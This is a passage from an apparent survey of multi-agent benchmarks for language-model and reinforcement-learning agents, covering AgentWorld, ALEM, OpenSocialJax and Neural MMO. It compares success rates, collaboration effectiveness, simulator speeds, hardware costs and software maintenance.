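The clearest measurements are of individual agents. Altera placed 25 agents too far apart to meet and told them to explore and gather. They collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour. In a four-hour run, 49 agents together collected about 320 of Minecraft's roughly 1,000 items before levelling off. These figures measure how well the agents gathered alone, so they are weak evidence about the benefits of living in a society.

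### Thirteen commands and a chat channel

In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise simulations like Project Sid for lacking concrete tasks with measurable outcomes. Their benchmark runs on Kaetram, an open-source online role-playing game. OpenAgents' *AgentWorld* (2025) announced the platform and listed ten commands for agents, while the benchmark has 13.

AgentWorld's map measures 1,056 × 768 tiles, about 50 times the area of Neural MMO's standard map. It has nine kinds of terrain, 144 kinds of monster, more than 380 items and 1,531 places to gather resources. A single attack command makes an agent walk to a monster, fight it and collect what it drops. Shu and colleagues wanted scores to depend on what agents decide to do and with whom, rather than on precise movement, which takes up much of an agent's effort in Minecraft.

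In each round, the agents take turns issuing one command each. They cannot see one another's observations or plans, so they can coordinate only through chat. A chat message counts as a command, so an agent that sends one can't also mine in that round. Each agent also receives a document with the recipes, monsters and resource locations relevant to the task.

Five people wrote the 100 main tasks, which are for 3 to 20 agents and have limits of 25 to 55 rounds. Nearly half are for three agents. The writers tested each task with two language models and revised it until agents failed only through their own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote 100 variants, which require more items, start agents further apart or give them less equipment.

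### From a log to a magic staff

The first task gives a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard 25 rounds to make a magic staff. One log makes four sticks, and a staff takes five sticks and a bead, which the wizard already has. A team could do it like this:

1. The lumberjack cuts two logs and transfers them to the woodworker.
2. The woodworker makes eight sticks.
3. The woodworker transfers five of them to the wizard.
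4. The wizard combines the sticks with the bead.

If the lumberjack hands over only one log, the team is one stick short, and an agent has to notice and ask for more. At the end, a short program checks whether any agent has a staff, so the team passes even if the woodworker ends up with it, although the stated goal is to equip the wizard.

Forge Vanguard, a task for ten agents, has a longer production chain. Miners dig ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into heavy swords and an axe. The agents start in different places with different skills. If the miners forget the coal, the smelter can't make bars and the smiths have nothing to forge, however well they understand smithing.

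### How much of the work counted

A team can succeed while most of its members waste their time. Shu and colleagues therefore also measure what they call causal collaboration effectiveness:

effectiveness = actions that contributed to success / all actions

AgentWorld uses GPT-4.1 to identify the contributing actions. The model first picks out the actions that completed the objective, such as crafting the staff. It then works backwards round by round and marks every action that helped make an already marked action possible. In one run of the staff task, it marked 12 of 27 actions (44%). A human annotator agreed with 69 of 84 sampled judgments. Two other judge models ranked the four main agent models in the same order as GPT-4.1.

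The table gives the average score over all tasks, counting failed tasks as zero, and the average over successful tasks only. Where Shu and colleagues don't report the second average, it is the overall average divided by the success rate.

| Model | Main tasks completed | Variants completed | Effectiveness, all main tasks | Effectiveness, successes only | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
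| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 24.0% | 32% | 61% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 26.0% | 29% | 65% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 21.0% | 21% | 57% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 10.0% | 13% | about 63% | 7.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 38.0% | 36.0% | 13% | about 34% | 13.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B (provisional) | 34.7% | 30.6% | 11% | about 32% | 47.5 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of all actions contribute, even for the best model. That figure is low largely because it counts every failure as zero. When Gemini's teams succeeded, about three-fifths of their actions helped. Muse-Glimmer and Gemma, which they added to the first four models, were much less efficient even when they succeeded. These two played version 1 of the variants, and it is unclear whether the others did, so their better scores on the variants may not be comparable.

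The first four models were small or superseded by late 2026, and the two added models are also fairly small. The best score, 52%, is therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest models could do.

### Where the teams went wrong

Averaged over the first four models, teams completed 12% of the coordination tasks and 20% of the construction tasks, though these are the rarest categories. Trading was hard too, with success rates from 8% to 46%. Every model completed at least half of the survival tasks. Twenty-seven of the 100 main tasks were not solved by any model.

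Shu and colleagues sorted 61 faulty messages from Gemini's games by type. In 23 of them, an agent asked about something already settled, such as whether the wizard had the sticks after the wizard had made the staff. In ten, an agent confused one agent with another, and in seven, an agent announced success too early. In one of the nine factual errors, an agent sent a smith gold nuggets instead of gold ore.

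Chatting more didn't reliably help the agents. GPT-5 Mini spent 26% of its actions on chat in failed tasks, while DeepSeek usually didn't send its first message until round five. Shu and colleagues also changed how Gemini 3 Flash's agents could work together.

| Setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random commands, no language model | 5.7% |
| Team with a plan written by people and no chat | 17.6% |
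| Team with no chat | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Standard team with chat | 52.0% |
| Team in which one agent sees all messages and coordinates | 60.0% |

Chat clearly matters, but the other differences are less certain than they look. Percentages such as 5.7% and 22.9% are consistent with runs on 35 tasks, whereas the standard team's 52% comes from all 100. On a subset of 35, the standard team completed 19 tasks (54.3%). If the comparisons used the same subset, the coordinator who saw every message added only two tasks. The single agent also had only one action per round, so part of the team's advantage may come from taking more actions.

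### Stronger models in generated worlds

Benchmarks with newer models suggest that the coordination problem persists beyond small models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a world built from Craftax-Coop, the three-player game with a Miner, a Forager and a Warrior. ALEM's map and the tasks that need teamwork change every episode. Two players may have to strike the same rock in the same step, or one may have to finish, within a time limit, what another started.

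On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available coordination reward with no training in the game, about the same as the 17.6% earned by agents trained with reinforcement learning for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 scored close to Gemini on ordinary tasks (11.8% against 13.8%) but earned only 4.2% of the coordination reward. When Tessera and colleagues removed communication, Gemini's coordination score fell to 5.3%, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only to 11.6%. Three of the researchers played the hardest setting once as a team and earned 22.1% of the total reward in 455 of the 10,000 steps. Gemini's total was 15.4%.

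Unlike AgentWorld, ALEM also mixes different models in one team. Six such teams scored on average 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the same models did when playing with copies of themselves, but slightly higher on ordinary tasks. Copies may share habits that help them coordinate, so AgentWorld's results could overstate how well agents work with unfamiliar agents, which Melting Pot tests.

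The newest models still struggle to share a resource. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes Melting Pot's river-cleaning and apple-harvesting games and generates new maps and hidden rules for each episode. To clean the river, agents must pick up two tools in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible pairs work, each with a different effect, which gives about 57.7 million possible sets of rules. Five copies of a model play five trials with the same map and rules, and they keep notes between trials but can't talk.

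Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games, and in the river game it improved sharply after the first trial. In the orchard, every team eventually ate all the apples, including teams of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Even the strongest model wrote about the dilemma in its notes and still depleted the apples or was exploited by others. Knowing about overuse does not seem to be enough to stop a group from doing it, though the ban on talking makes restraint harder and each model played only three generated configurations per game.

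### What the study of curricula loses

AgentWorld varies the goal and the team, but the map stays the same and no policy learns from one task to the next. Its tasks therefore measure what a model can already do, not whether practising the staff task first would help with Forge Vanguard. A model trained on the public tasks could memorise where the ore is, just as Procgen agents memorise a small set of levels.

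The documents also supply much of what agents would otherwise learn from a curriculum. When Shu and colleagues withheld them, success on the 35-task subset fell from 54.3% to 29.4%. Randomizing the starting positions instead lowered it only to 51.4%, a difference of one task, so moving the starting point evidently adds little difficulty for agents that know where everything is.

ALEM would suit a curriculum better, because one setting, α, controls how hard coordination is without changing the map. A player doing a job outside its specialism succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is 70% on the easy setting and 10% on the hard one. Raising α also shortens the time players have to finish a teammate's work. A program could raise α as a team improves, but Tessera and colleagues used fixed settings and tested their language models without training them.

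### Training language models in shared worlds

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, train language models with reinforcement learning in versions of Clean Up, Commons Harvest and the cooking game Overcooked. Before this training, a model with four billion parameters did not have enough general knowledge to play Clean Up well. Choosing one movement at a time, it fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of its turns and never turned to face the dirt. Reinforcement learning on the same small moves raised that figure to 98.4%.

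The solution was to give the model a short menu of larger actions, such as "clean the dirt at this position", and let an ordinary program work out the steps. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, drafted the possible actions once from the game's source code. Each player also had its own small set of trainable weights, so that players could take on different roles. In Clean Up, some became cleaners and others eaters without being assigned these roles.

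The training took small models from no reward to competent play in all three games, but higher reward did not always mean better teamwork. In one Overcooked kitchen, a single agent learned to do all the work while its partner stood idle, though the agents cooperated in a kitchen whose layout forced them to hand things over. In Commons Harvest, by contrast, Mao and Perrault found that reward barely rose even though the apple patches survived much better.

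Two-player training also worked in small Minecraft tasks. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) trained pairs of agents in which one could harvest wood and the other stone and iron, so each had to tell its partner about resources it couldn't collect itself. A small extra network learned to estimate what the agent couldn't see and what its partner would do next. Success rose from zero to 92.8% in gathering and 94.4% in building a bridge. An agent trained alone reached 30.1% on the bridge task. The games last only four turns and use tiny maps. The bridge task had six maps for training and three for testing, so the result is weak evidence about new terrain.

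Training has also spread to games that consist mostly of talk. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes an arena that uses conversations to reward players for reading and influencing each other. The arena has no terrain or scarce resources, so it can't test how a world's physical features lead players from one skill to the next.

Agents can also improve without any change to the model's weights. In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three agents, each in its own copy of a Minecraft world. The agents set their own goals. At dawn each day, they wrote down lessons and saved useful programs, which the others could run. Every two days, the system merged the lessons into a shared store.

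Groups built on four different language models all obtained obsidian within 30 game days, and three of the four reached the Nether, a dangerous underworld entered through an obsidian portal. A version of Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent with an automatic curriculum, did neither in the same time. When Yuan and colleagues gave the accumulated knowledge to new agents built on another model, those agents survived better and progressed further.

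Of these projects, this one comes closest to letting agents build their own curriculum, because each program they save makes harder goals practical. The evidence that sharing caused the progress is weaker, since the control agents lacked memory, reflection and saved programs as well as shared knowledge. Every run also used the same world seed, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would perform on unfamiliar maps.

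## Speed, cost, licences and upkeep

Agents in these worlds often need billions of steps of practice, so a slow simulator can make an experiment impractical for anyone without a large computing cluster. Suarez could simulate Crafter, the game that Craftax-Classic copies, at no more than 2,800 steps per second on a desktop with a 24-core processor. At that rate, a billion steps would take more than four days, not counting the time for learning. Matthews and colleagues simulated a billion steps of Craftax-Classic and trained a PPO agent on them in 51 minutes on one graphics card. At these speeds, comparing four methods with three runs each would take about 50 days on Crafter and ten hours on Craftax-Classic.

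Researchers need so many runs because results vary with chance and with the learner's settings. PufferAI, Suarez's company, complains that researchers report a 20% gain for a new algorithm when the choice of settings alone can make a threefold difference. It can take hundreds of runs to tell whether a gain comes from the algorithm or the settings.

Cobbe and colleagues recommended a single set of 500 levels for the standard Procgen test because they thought it impractical to keep repeating their experiments on sets of up to 100,000.

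### Why speed figures mislead

An *agent step* is one action by one agent, while an *environment step* moves the whole world forward once. In a world with 128 living agents, one environment step contains 128 agent steps. Some researchers report one unit and some the other, so a comparison has to start with a conversion:

agent steps per second = environment steps per second × number of agents

Al Omari and colleagues trained four agents in Craftax-MA for 250 million environment steps in 57 minutes on one Nvidia L40S graphics card. Suárez and colleagues measured Neural MMO 2.0 at about 3,000 agent steps per second on one processor core.

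| | Environment steps per second | Agent steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax-MA, 4 agents | 250,000,000 / 3,420 ≈ 73,100 | 73,100 × 4 ≈ 292,000 |
| Neural MMO 2.0, 128 agents | 3,000 / 128 ≈ 23 | 3,000 |

Craftax-MA looks about 3,100 times as fast as Neural MMO in environment steps but only 97 times as fast in agent steps. Both ratios compare Craftax-MA on a graphics card with Neural MMO on a single processor core. Suarez ran Neural MMO 2.0 at 19,000 agent steps per second using every core of his desktop, which cuts the agent-step ratio to about 15. The real gap is wider, because only the Craftax-MA figure includes learning.

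Multiplying the speed of one core by the number of cores overestimates the speed of the whole machine. Suarez measured 2,400 steps per second for Neural MMO 2.0 on one core, which predicts 57,600 on 24 cores, three times the speed he measured. Procgen's BigFish ran at 25,000 steps per second on one core and 150,000 on the whole machine, a quarter of the predicted speed. Sixteen of the 24 cores are a slower type, and the cores also spend time coordinating.

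Measured speed also depends on what the agents do during the test. Suárez and colleagues had their agents act at random. They also switched off death, because dead agents need no computation and would have made the simulator look faster. Other benchmarks may be less careful. A program that counts all 128 agents when only 13 are alive would overstate the speed about tenfold.

Resets can make a speed figure understate how fast a simulator will run with trained agents. In Suarez's test, Neural MMO 2.0 spent 68% of its time resetting the world, and Crafter spent 80%. Agents that survive longer trigger fewer resets, so the simulator may speed up as they learn.

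Suárez and colleagues state that one core simulates Neural MMO 2.0 at 5,000 times real time per agent. However, they also report 3,000 agent steps per second. Since each step covers 0.6 seconds of game time, that is 1,800 times real time per agent, or about 14 times real time for the whole world of 128 agents.

The largest source of confusion is quoting the simulator's speed without the learning. Training also includes choosing actions and updating the policy. Suppose a simulator runs at 1 million steps per second, the rest of the program handles 300,000, and the two take turns:

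1 / (1/1,000,000 + 1/300,000) ≈ 231,000 steps per second

A simulator ten times as fast would raise this only to about 291,000, a gain of 26%. On Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues needed about 24 hours of GPU time for 200 million steps. That is about 2,300 steps per second, although one CPU core can simulate thousands of steps per second.

Putting the simulator on the graphics card doesn't guarantee fast training. Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive 2.0* describes GPUDrive, a driving simulator that ran very fast by itself but trained agents at only about 50,000 steps per second. Most of the delay came from how the program arranged data in memory and grouped it into batches. The lab and PufferAI then rebuilt the system.

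### What each platform costs to run

**Procgen.** A standard run on one game takes about 24 GPU-hours and 60 CPU-core-hours, so one run on each of the 16 games takes about 384 GPU-hours. Easy mode, which Cobbe and colleagues included for researchers with less computing power, takes about 3 GPU-hours per game, or 48 for all 16. These times are for 2019 hardware and software.

**Neural MMO.** Version 2.0 simulates the game about three times as fast as version 1, which ran at 800 to 1,000 agent steps per second on a core. Training was much slower than simulation. The top entries in the 2023 competition trained for eight hours on an A100 card, which works out at about 520 to 760 agent steps per second. Suarez's *PufferLib* (2024) reports that entrants could train a competent policy in as little as eight hours on a single desktop. Meta MMO is a version with several small games. One of its developers,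 kywch, reported in *Meta MMO* that training was up to three times as fast as in Neural MMO 2, which allowed billion-step experiments on a gaming desktop.

Neural MMO 3 is far faster. Its 640-billion-step run took 80 hours on six RTX 4090 cards:

640,000,000,000 / 288,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 million steps per second

That is about 370,000 per card, roughly 500 to 700 times the training speed of the 2023 entries. These must be agent steps, because at 0.6 seconds each they add up to the 12,000 years of play Suarez reports. Part of the gain comes from smaller observations. Suarez puts the run's total at over a petabyte, or about 1.6 kilobytes per step, compared with 10 kilobytes in version 2.0.

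The hardware was cheap for a laboratory, though expensive for an individual. PufferAI gives a retail price of about $4,000 for each of its RTX 4090 desktops, so six would cost about $24,000. It built its cluster of eight desktops for about $35,000, compared with more than $100,000 for a server with eight A100 cards.

**Melting Pot.** Leibo and colleagues tried three algorithms on 21 games, which took 63 runs even without the prosocial versions. In the 16-player orchard game, a billion steps per agent is 16 billion agent steps in total. The agents learn from images, as Procgen's do. At Procgen's 2019 training speed, the orchard run would take 80 days on one graphics card, so DeepMind presumably spread the work over many machines. Smaller groups can use the games with less compute, as Qiu and colleagues did with RPM.

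**XLand.** In the *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* experiments, the single-player AdA trained for 100 billion steps and the two-player version for 70 billion. Neural MMO 3's largest run had more than six times as many steps as the single-player run, but it didn't necessarily use more computing power. AdA's single-player network has 353 million parameters and its two-player network has 533 million, more than a hundred times as many as the 2 to 3 million in the networks PufferAI usually trains on Neural MMO.

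With networks of that size, the simulator can take up little of the training time. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026; abstract on the research site Wizwand) found that their fast simulators took less than 4% of training time with a 200-million-parameter network. XLand's 3D graphics may take a larger share. Still, a faster simulator would help a university group much more with training small networks than with repeating AdA.

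Matthews and colleagues report that a billion steps of the full Craftax game take about an hour on an RTX 4090, or 278,000 steps per second including learning. Their standard test gives agents a list of numbers describing the visible tiles and the inventory. The version with images runs about ten times slower, so part of Craftax's speed advantage over games that draw images comes from not drawing them.

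Each environment step takes longer with several agents. Craftax-Coop's three agents trained for 250 million environment steps in 52 minutes, or about 240,000 agent steps per second. At Craftax-MA's measured speed, a billion environment steps would take just under four hours with four agents.

### Two ways to make a world fast

Usually, the processor simulates the game and the graphics chip runs the policy, so the computer has to copy observations to the graphics chip and actions back at every step. Suarez writes that slow games and old software often leave the graphics chip working at only 5% to 20% of its capacity.

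Craftax avoids the copying by simulating its worlds, running the policy and training it on the same graphics chip. Its designers wrote it in *JAX*, a library that compiles Python code for such chips, and they simulate up to 4,096 worlds at once.

This limits how programmers can write the game. A graphics chip is fast because it applies one instruction to thousands of pieces of data at once, so the worlds have to run in lockstep. Each list needs a fixed length, such as a maximum number of zombies, even when most of its slots are empty. If the player is fighting in one world and sleeping in another, the chip usually computes both outcomes for both worlds and discards the ones that don't apply. A new rule can therefore slow down every world, including those where it never comes up.

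The same style of programming makes curricula easier to build, because a JAX program keeps the complete state of a Craftax world in one object that a teacher can copy or edit. Matthews and colleagues point out that this makes unsupervised environment design easy to apply.

Suarez instead wrote the games in C, which compiles into fast processor instructions. He reports that each of PufferLib's 12 main C worlds, including Neural MMO 3, runs at more than a million steps per second on one core. The worlds write their observations directly into memory that the training program can read, which avoids several rounds of copying.

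PufferLib also divides the worlds into two groups, so the processor can simulate one while the graphics chip chooses actions for the other. PufferAI estimates that, over a billion steps in a world that runs at a million steps per second, this cuts the time spent waiting for the simulator from about 15 minutes to about ten seconds.

PufferAI has since moved closer to the first route. By October 2026, it had rewritten PufferLib's training program in CUDA C, a form of C for Nvidia's graphics chips. The new version can also run worlds on the graphics chip if they are written for it.

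### Does JAX lead to simpler worlds?

Sullivan and colleagues accept that JAX can produce results hundreds of times faster than CPU-based games. But they argue that its strict rules slow development and reward researchers for building simplistic worlds. They doubt that JAX simulations can easily become as complex as research games written for the CPU, let alone commercial video games. If they are right, researchers may test curricula mainly on worlds too simple to need them.

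Suarez makes a related argument for C, which he considers much easier to write than fast GPU code. Independent contributors wrote about half of PufferLib's 20,000 lines of game code, and many of them had never worked on reinforcement learning. He thinks only certain worlds, such as those with a lot of physics, make sense on a GPU.

Craftax is the best counterexample to the claim that fast environments must be simple. It has 19 kinds of creature, yet Matthews and colleagues measured it at 169 times the speed of Crafter. Trained neural networks still score poorly on it, and that difficulty is the kind of complexity that matters most for research. Craftax shows that people can write a complex game in JAX, but not that they can write one quickly. Its designers describe it as easier than NetHack, which runs on a CPU, and it has no counterpart to Neural MMO's 128 players and market.

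Writing for JAX may be starting to take less work. Karten and colleagues translated Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator, into JAX and built a second game from a specification collected from the web. Where an original existed, they checked that their version behaved like it. Sullivan and colleagues' claim about slow development was reasonable for hand-written code, but it will weaken if such translation becomes routine.

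Training at hundreds of thousands of steps per second is a reason to keep observations and networks small, whatever language the environment is written in. Neural MMO 3, for example, is written in C but still has smaller observations.

The two routes also reach similar training speeds. On the same model of graphics card, Craftax trains at about 278,000 steps per second and Neural MMO 3 averaged about 370,000 in its largest run. The networks and games differ, so the gap doesn't show that C is faster. The speeds are close enough to suggest that a researcher could choose whichever route makes the desired world easier to write.

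### What researchers can use in late 2026

Neural MMO 2.0, PufferLib and Choe and colleagues' Meta MMO use the *MIT licence*, which lets anyone use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Procgen is open source, and the code for Craftax and its multi-agent versions is public. DeepMind never released XLand, which Suárez and colleagues think would be too expensive for most universities anyway. The open alternative, XLand-MiniGrid, is also written in JAX, and its fastest reported training speed is at least 5.8 million steps per second.

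| Platform | Speed | Smallest practical hardware | Access | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | 25,000 steps/s on one core, simulation only | One graphics card, 3 hours per game in easy mode | Open source | Still in research use, but PufferLib has dropped it |
| Neural MMO 2.0 | 3,000 agent steps/s on one core, simulation only | One desktop with a graphics card, about 8 hours | MIT licence | Succeeded by version 3 |
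| Neural MMO 3 | 370,000 agent steps/s per RTX 4090, with training | One Nvidia graphics card | MIT licence, through PufferLib | PufferLib under active development |
| Melting Pot | – | – | Open code | Little growth since version 2.0 in 2022 |
| XLand 2.0 | – | – | Never released | Closed |
| Craftax | 278,000 steps/s on one RTX 4090, with training | One graphics card, about an hour per billion steps | Public code | Still in research use |
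| Craftax-MA | 292,000 agent steps/s on one L40S, with training | One graphics card, about an hour per 250 million environment steps | Public code | Published in 2025 |

Most researchers connect worlds to their training programs through an *interface standard*, a shared set of commands such as "reset the world" and "take this action". OpenAI published the best-known one, Gym, in 2016. An independent group took over its maintenance in 2021 and continued it as Gymnasium a year later. Nobody maintains Gym any more. Neural MMO 2.0 uses PettingZoo, the version for several agents. Craftax uses Gymnax, a JAX equivalent, and Craftax-MA uses JaxMARL, which includes ready-made multi-agent learning algorithms.

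Sullivan and colleagues note that curriculum libraries written for JAX only moderately speed up complex games that run on the CPU, and are as hard to port to other software as most curriculum code. Someone who develops a curriculum on Craftax would therefore have to rewrite much of it to test it on Neural MMO 2.0.

Installation is another obstacle. Suárez wrote in 2024 that Neural MMO 2.0 could take weeks to get running with other learning software. Some older games need several hours to build their supporting programs, and an upgrade to Python 3.11 broke a few important ones. For version 2.0, Suárez and colleagues supplied a standard Python package, a ready-made container and a trained baseline agent, which spare users much of this work.

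That baseline depends on PufferLib, though, which changes fast. Version 3.0 was the latest in August 2025, and by October 2026 PufferAI was documenting version 5.0. The new version has no ready-made package, so users download the source code with a script or run it in a container, and they need an Nvidia card for training. PufferAI also removed support for outside games written in Python, saying they were at least 100 times slower than PufferLib. It plans to support Atari games again, and "maybe" Procgen, when it has time.

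In September 2024, version 2.0 was still the latest in the Neural MMO project's release log, and version 3 later came out inside PufferLib. Repeating the 2023 competition, or Sullivan and colleagues' curriculum tests on Neural MMO 2.0, therefore requires old versions of both the game and PufferLib. Version 3 is the better choice for a new project, but its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.
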